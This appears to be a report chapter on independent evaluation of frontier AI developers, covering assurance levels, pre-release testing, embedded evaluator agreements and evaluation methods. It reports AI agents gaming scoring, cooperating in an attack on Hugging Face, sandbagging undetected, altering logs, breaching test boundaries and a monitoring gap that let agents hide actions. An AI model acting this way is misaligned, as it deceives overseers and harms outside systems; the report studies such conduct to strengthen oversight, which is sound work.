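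Evaluators also have material to keep secret from the company. In an ordinary test, their prompts go to the company's servers, where staff could read them and later train a model to handle them. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its evaluations and withholds the solutions. It reports only overall scores, so that a developer can't target particular tasks, and it keeps a separate set of tasks private. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, SecureBio has reason to suspect that the model has seen the shared ones before. These measures limit what a company learns, but they don't physically stop it from recording the prompts it receives.

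Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to work in secure environments where the company cannot watch or influence the tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, has a pilot with Google DeepMind that lets an outsider test a model without the company seeing the prompts.

One technology for this kind of test is the secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a computer chip. The company loads its model into the enclave in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends encrypted prompts. The chip decrypts both only inside the enclave and returns the answers to the evaluator, so she never gets the weights and the company never reads the questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, built by the non-profit OpenMined, on Nvidia chips. They used only small models not in commercial service, and Charnock and colleagues think such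 tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. Secret prompts also don't prove that the model in the enclave is the one customers will use, so the evaluator has to establish that separately.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much its conclusion depends on trusting the company, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

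| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its reasoning and logits; some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; detailed safety documents; decision records; staff interviews | That the areas not examined resemble those examined, and that the company isn't deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
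| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; records of computing use; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | That the verification methods have no unknown flaws | Several million dollars a year |

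Brundage and colleagues admit that their cost figures are loose guesses. The levels follow from the worry that an auditor can assess what she examined correctly and still be wrong about the company. The company may have a riskier model that she never saw, or it may change a filter or add a tool after she leaves. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a chatbot gets control of other software. The public product may also be secure while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected server.

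At AAL-1, an auditor runs her own tests for dangerous abilities, reads the documents the company supplies and interviews a few key staff about who is responsible for what. She can find abilities that standard methods bring out and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork, but not a second, undisclosed system, and she is unlikely to notice if the paperwork misdescribes what staff do. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

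An auditor at AAL-2 gathers more of the evidence herself. She repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether staff ran them as described, and compares the model she tested with the one customers use. She also reads the records of release decisions and asks people in several departments how they made those decisions. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results. A company could probably still deceive her by hiding a whole project.

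AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. The auditors stay for years, may examine anything, and are paid by someone other than the company. They also track how the company uses its computing power, because a large secret training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. Several independent teams would inspect buildings without warning and check hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control, and think governments might need it to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

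The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, mainly because it is the most auditors can already do. Some other industries wouldn't call such limited work an audit, but it still provides more evidence than a company's assessment of itself. For the most advanced developers, the paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal, and in January 2026 it predicted that this would become practical by the middle of the year. It judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with current technology. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out these audits, so they have some interest in the demand for them, though the paper is frank about how little AAL-1 can establish.

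The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, describes a more modest role for outsiders. In its account, internal teams carry out the main assessment, and outside assessors are brought in where appropriate to confirm the company's claims, apply independent methods and supply missing expertise. Those purposes fit the two lower levels well, but an auditor trying to catch a dishonest company would need powers that the company couldn't withhold whenever it judged them inappropriate.

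### Tests before release

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators must be able to ask the model open-ended questions and, ideally, examine its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND and AVERI among the forum's founding members, so the standard largely reflects what evaluators want. But the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions, and the standard also places duties on evaluators, such as disclosing conflicts of interest.

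SecureBio is one evaluator that applies the standard. It asks for the model as customers will get it and for a version without safety filters or safety training. It publishes which versions it had, for how long, and whether that access was enough. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds information that could be dangerous, and tells readers whether the omissions affect its conclusions.

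The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how SecureBio's specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned the OpenAI model directly. They found that it meaningfully helped experts with dual-use tasks (legitimate work that could also serve a harmful purpose), though people still had to supply judgement and perspective. Without some of its safeguards, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information. These findings concern experts, and a novice might not be able to use the same help. SecureBio evaluated the safeguards later, after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group.

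SecureBio got four of the agreed five business days with OpenAI's Astra, spread over six calendar days. According to the AEF-1 standard, 20 business days are often necessary. NPR found these figures in a disclosure that SecureBio published under the standard.

Short testing periods limit what evaluators can conclude. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat tests that went wrong, so they rely on methods they already have. If four days of testing found no dangerous ability, it would be reasonable to conclude only that existing tests had found nothing obvious.

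Other developers have given evaluators similarly little time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies can reply that long tests delay releases, and that a model may change so much in 20 days that evaluators end up testing an outdated version. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that evaluators could partly solve this by testing the model's underlying abilities early and leaving the safeguards, which need to be in their final form, until last.

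SecureBio could use AEF-1 to tell the public about the shortfall, but not to make OpenAI provide more time. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

The standard also doesn't help groups that never get enough access to use it. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that groups which designed their own tests but didn't control the resources to run them were at best partly independent. The same division appeared in a joint exercise between governments in 2025. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main tests. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running the models.

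### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can also check a company's argument about its models. Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how much danger it thinks its models pose and why. METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first two covered whole reports on sabotage, the risk that a model deliberately undermines the work people give it. One report was a pilot from summer 2025, and the other was about Claude Opus 4.6. The later three reviews each covered one section of a broader report. Two examined Anthropic's February and August 2026 sections on the risks of automating AI research, and one examined its August section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

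A review of this kind can catch errors that a test would miss. A company might consider sabotage unlikely because its model isn't capable enough and its monitoring would catch any attempt. A reviewer can ask whether the company's tests drew out the model's full ability and whether the monitoring covers everywhere that staff use the model. She can also ask whether the two safeguards might fail together, since a more capable model could be harder to monitor. If the company shows her evidence it left out of the public version, she can tell readers whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

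An outside evaluator usually can't confirm that a company's description of itself is true. Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review among the earliest AAL-1 audits, in which auditors take a company's statements largely at face value. For example, an evaluator might find a weakness in the company's monitoring plan but never learn that a team had switched the monitoring off.

The published reviews also came out well after the reports. METR's review of the February section came out on 8 May, and its reviews of the August sections on 20 October and 5 November. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had tested separately before its release. Anthropic may have received METR's comments earlier, but readers deciding in September whether to trust the August report did not have them.

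METR has done similar work for OpenAI. In 2025 it reviewed the methods OpenAI used to study the dangers of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and made recommendations. It later published a summary of its recommendations along with OpenAI's follow-up. That is more useful to outside readers than a statement that a company consulted an expert, because they can compare the advice with what the company did about it.

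### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how companies use AI internally as well as the individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, and METR published the report in May 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR also drew on its own tests, published research and a three-week exercise in which one of its staff tested Anthropic's internal monitoring systems.

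METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (what harm they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

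Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion from released products, because it depended on unreleased models and on how companies supervised them. Examining internal use also lets evaluators avoid the rush before a launch. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

The companies had less control over the text than in METR's earlier work, when METR had to submit certain reports for their approval. They could decide what non-public information METR disclosed, but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, then made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

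Companies could also withdraw at any time before approving the use of their information. METR would not announce a withdrawal, so a company unhappy with the direction of the work could have left without the public finding out. Participants could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR promised to tell readers only about removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

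METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers can therefore learn what METR thought of the four companies as a group, but cannot reliably tell which one managed the risk worst. METR stood by its conclusions and said future assessments needed clearer rules on disclosure.

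The exercise covered company practices, as an AAL-2 audit would in Brundage and colleagues' terms, but the assessment window was only four weeks and much of the evidence was information the companies had chosen to provide.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, outsiders had a different task, reconstructing an accident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July but could not explain from its side why it had happened. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI held the evidence about what those agents had been doing and why.

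OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack on 26 August. METR reported that agents which were supposed to be isolated from one another had cooperated, and that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined in. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This matters for preventing another attack, because locking away the answers would do little to stop agents that are trying to find out what earns a good score.

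METR's finding about motive is less certain than its count of agents. Investigators have to infer an agent's aims from what it did and wrote, and its written reasoning may be an incomplete account of how it chose its actions. Investigators also can't tell from one incident how often similar agents would behave this way. To estimate that, researchers would need the records of the original attack and continuing access to the same models, so that they could run them many times under varied conditions. Two weeks after the attack, METR published a guide to the questions such outside investigations should answer, the access they might need and how investigators should share their findings.

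An outside investigation depends on the quality of the company's records. If an AI agent has altered the logs, an investigator can still reach the wrong conclusion after examining all of them. In October METR warned that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure.

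## What is an embedded evaluator, and what have the first agreements delivered?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works temporarily inside an AI company, in principle with nearly the same access as an employee. Visiting testers mostly examine a model the company has already built, while an embedded evaluator is also supposed to see how the company trains its models and decides whether to release them, and to hear what its staff think about both.

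### What an evaluator can check from inside

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was a typical engagement. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI gave it remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier study of four companies. METR could test the models itself, but it depended on those answers for information about OpenAI's internal practices. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

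An embedded evaluator could watch a model being trained. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they train it. By comparing checkpoints, the evaluator might find when the model began to hide failed work and what the training was rewarding at the time. If later training taught the model to behave well only when it detected signs of a test, an outside evaluator with access only to the final version could easily miss the problem.

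Release decisions are also easier to check from inside the company. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim that its internal experts agreed with it about the model's autonomy. An embedded evaluator could read what the experts wrote, see whether they wrote it before or after the release, and ask whether anyone had disagreed.

Staff can also point an evaluator to problems she wouldn't have thought to look for in documents. For example, an engineer may mention that a monitoring tool doesn't cover one team's computers.

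With all three kinds of evidence, an evaluator can compare a company's safety commitments with what its staff do. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic likens this to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while AI companies have so far chosen their own evaluators and negotiated what they may see.

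### The pledges of 12 September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. He wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei wrote that they could check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts". They would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished products and how it trained its models.

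Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that its evaluators would be permanent and have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They could also publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X the same day. He called giving independent evaluators employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

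"Employee-like" is a loose standard because a company's employees don't all see the same things. A safety researcher may be able to read training logs that a salesperson can't. Anthropic's pledge was easier to check because it specified which employees' access the evaluators would match.

### Anthropic's agreements with Faculty and METR

Anthropic announced its first agreement six days later, with Accenture's Faculty. Faculty would test models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. The work would include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make models misbehave. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access "comparable to an employee's", which lets them follow training and release decisions and speak directly to staff.

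Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That forecast covers spending on a new line of business and doesn't show how many people would work inside Anthropic or what they could publish. Anthropic said many details were still undecided. The agreement isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

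The right to publish proved harder to settle. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, and another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

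The fear is reasonable, but the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A new training method might be commercially valuable and also make a model more likely to deceive people. If the company can remove every mention of the method, the evaluator may have to publish a warning without the evidence for it.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

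By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible in at least some of the talks, and a week later it announced its agreement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that the design could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports, however, that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the need is strong enough.

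Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. In return, the team must keep its work separate even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

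These terms are close to Amodei's pledge. They differ mainly in the excluded categories and the redactions, which give Anthropic some control over the text, but much less than a right of approval.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is developing three tiers of access:

- First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
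- Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In October Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. That seems to include Faculty, the first company to get the title of embedded evaluator, so Faculty may have less access than the title suggests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

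### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI called the four organisations "embedded assessors" and offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff among those resources.

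Anthropic gave METR broad access and let it look for problems, while OpenAI gave each organisation a defined task. The terms differ considerably between assessors, and the newsletter thezvi quotes them at length.

| Evaluator and company | Scope | Length and staff | Access | Who pays | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model testing, alignment and safeguards | Investment planned over five years; team size unclear | Announced as "comparable to an employee's"; apparently more limited in October | Anthropic | Apparently limited at first |
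| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Pledged as permanent; six people | Similar to Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, with some exclusions | METR, under the plan described in September | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months; six people | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Unclear; OpenAI supplies computing power | Two reports, subject to redactions |
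| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Unclear | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Findings, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; team size unclear | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents; some researchers | Unclear; OpenAI supplies computing power | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
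| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training through models' internals | Unclear | Model internals | Unclear | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In such training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, so it can learn to cheat if cheating earns a reward. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the run. It had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment and asked to investigate internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

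Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after the later stages of training. This could show whether OpenAI's reassuring results come from weak tests. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a longer assessment, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would cover how test results affect release decisions, which is closer to Amodei's idea of verifying what a company does.

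### Apollo's assignment, step by step

Apollo's agreement is the clearest example of how OpenAI's rules work. Six people will spend four months inside the company. If they all work full time, that comes to 24 person-months, far more than the few days evaluators often get before a release. They will assess four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert efforts to work against their developers.
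2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

To test the first claim, Apollo could search the training data for tasks on which a model earned rewards by evading a safeguard. It could then compare checkpoints from before and after the model practised those tasks. To test the second claim, it could run new tests on the same models, using the tools and computing power that OpenAI has agreed to provide.

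The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If OpenAI's monitoring records contain no attempts at subversion, there may have been none, or the monitors may have missed them. Apollo therefore needs to know how often the monitors catch subversive reasoning before it can say much about how rarely models attempt subversion. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection. Each will explain its methods and limits, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess.

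Several rules determine what Apollo can learn and publish. First, OpenAI keeps a list of employees the assessors may speak to freely. If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees too. But an employee who suspects a manager is hiding a problem may not want the company to know she has approached an assessor. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, allegedly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration, which may make other staff more cautious.

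Assessors also have no access to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use at work, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. Formal documents usually record a company's decision, but messages may also show who objected and whether staff knew about a problem before they reported it. Without the messages, Apollo has to learn this from interviews or other records.

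OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms prevent OpenAI from quietly weakening a report, but readers may still get a serious conclusion without seeing much of the evidence for it.

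Under the strictest rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, publish the finding whether or not OpenAI confirmed her account. But if she says that a manager told the team to ignore a worrying test result, the only written trace might be a Slack message, which Apollo can't read. If OpenAI then declined to attest to the conversation, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer had said.

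Requiring confirmation is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a careful evaluator would look for a second source anyway. But OpenAI controls much of the evidence that could confirm an employee's account. The rules are harder to defend in combination than individually.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics of the agreements mostly welcomed the work but objected to how OpenAI described it. Von Arx said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. The published terms support her reading, because OpenAI promised Apollo and Transluce conversations with researchers but did not list any in METR's assignment. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" without access to Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

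Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why those negotiations were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. All three have a personal grievance against OpenAI, but anyone can check their main criticism by comparing the terms it rests on with the pledge.

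Goodfire's agreement looks most like ordinary contract work. Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. The work may well make models safer, but it isn't designed to show the public whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

thezvi pointed out that none of the four initial assignments is a general check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Under Amodei's proposal, such a check was one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's scope extremely narrow but considered the agreements reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treated them as a first step.

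OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under September's voluntary White House Accord.

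It is true that standards aren't settled, and Anthropic had said so too. That explains why the two companies' agreements differ and why OpenAI might want to begin with pilots, but not why OpenAI offered so much less than Altman had promised. Anthropic had no settled standards to follow either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI also had proposals to draw on. The day before Anthropic announced that agreement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access and redactions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo partly meets the request for openness, but its rules on contact with staff are hard to reconcile with private interviews.

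By the end of November, OpenAI had given several credible evaluators more time and material than they usually get, but not employee-like access in the ordinary sense of the term. Anthropic had come much closer to that, though with only one evaluator, and readers can't yet judge how often Anthropic will use its power to redact.

### The first findings

The first published findings from embedded work at OpenAI came from a pilot that began before either pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

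In about three weeks, the two researchers found serious new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI would need this system's records to show that its agents were behaving well. Outsiders can't buy and test the system, so these findings are strong evidence for the value of inside access.

The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and not until 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to say independently that it had done so. Apollo's later agreement is better in this respect.

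There is less evidence about Anthropic's arrangement. METR's two reviews of the August risk report came out soon after Anthropic announced the embedded team. But that team works separately from METR's other projects with the company, so the reviews may have drawn little on the new access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive said that work with embedded evaluators had begun and proposed making them part of future AI legislation.

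The OpenAI pilot also shows why the length of an agreement matters. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood, whose researchers had left the building in August, had not verified the fixes.

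## What technical skills does the work take?

The two researchers who found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system had about three weeks to understand the company's software, work out how an AI agent might get past it, and explain the weaknesses without teaching others to exploit them. Few people could do all of this alone, so evaluators work in teams that combine software engineering, statistics, security and subject knowledge. Watchdogs rely more on close reading of documents.

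### Building tasks

A test of an AI agent needs a task, a computer for the agent to use and a way of scoring the result. Whoever builds the test has to make sure that the task is possible, the instructions are clear and the agent can't pass by taking a shortcut. Finding those shortcuts means examining the test as a hacker would. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol took several. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

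Tasks that a computer can score are easy to repeat, but they give an unbalanced picture of what agents can do. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, asks an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents can finish MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Agents did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of how an opponent would react. METR also set them eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

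An agent can also pass a test without doing the job well. In one of its *Notes*, from March 2026, METR examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software faults and the fixes are scored automatically. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

Engineers also have to build the software that runs the tests. Each run needs a sealed-off computer, a time limit and a complete record of what the agent did. METR built Hawk, a platform for running evaluations in the cloud at very large scale, and has released the code for others to use.

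### Elicitation

An agent that can't see the results of its commands can't correct its mistakes, so it may fail a task that the model could otherwise do. Much of elicitation is removing such handicaps. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In February 2026 METR measured time horizons using Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Comparing set-ups can show whether an evaluator's software is limiting a model's performance.

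Refusals can hide ability too. If a model answers 60 of 100 biology questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30, its score of 60% may understate what it knows, because someone who got round its safeguards could obtain more answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI as saying that it counts refusals as successes and treats the result as a cautious upper limit. In this example, that would raise the score to 90%. But the adjustment can also exaggerate progress, and the article suggests that it may explain the few large jumps in Astra's scores.

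A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company told Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without alerting even the monitors designed to catch this. The result doesn't show that Astra underperforms by choice, but it does give evaluators less reason to treat a low score as the limit of a model's ability.

### How much a clean result can prove

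Evaluators often want to know whether a model ever does something harmful. If it does nothing harmful in their tests, they can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often it would, but no number of tests can prove that it never will.

Suppose the model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

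(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Suppose an evaluator has a model for six calendar days, as SecureBio had with Astra. Each task takes two hours, and she runs 100 agents in parallel around the clock. That gives 12 rounds a day, so n = 100 × 12 × 6 = 7,200. If she sees no bad behaviour, the upper bound is 3/7,200, or 1 in 2,400. This is reassuring for a small trial, but less so for a popular product, because if customers ran a million such tasks a day, the model could still misbehave more than 400 times daily.

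The bound is also weaker than it looks if the runs aren't independent. For example, the 7,200 runs might consist of 72 tasks, each repeated 100 times. If each task either always or never provokes the behaviour, the repeats add no information, so the evaluator effectively has 72 runs and a bound of about 1 in 24. Agents that can communicate with one another, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack, aren't independent either.

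The formula also holds only if the evaluator notices every case. If her scoring method detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 1 in 1,200.

Even a large, careful sample gives evaluators little information about situations that the tasks leave out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which the model could apparently reach the internet. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions forbade access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, according to OpenAI. An evaluator who had used only the second set of instructions would have correctly reported a rate about 30 times lower for her test, but that rate would have been wrong for users who write vaguer instructions.

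### Reading transcripts

A transcript is the record of a run, including the agent's commands, their results and sometimes its reasoning. One person would need 600 hours to read 7,200 transcripts at five minutes each. Evaluators therefore often have another AI model search the transcripts first, and people then read the cases it flags and a sample of the rest.

People still need to read some transcripts because the model searching them makes mistakes. In one OpenAI test, a monitoring model had to detect whether an agent had acted without the user's permission. It missed two violations after long reasoning confused it about, among other things, whether approval came before or after the agent ran its code. Elsewhere, OpenAI's staff had to read the transcripts themselves to learn that most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements with the scoring system, and that the agent had hidden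 nothing.

Old transcripts can reveal problems that nobody was looking for at the time. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations. A summary score would not have revealed this, because it records only whether the agent solved the task.

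### Interpretability

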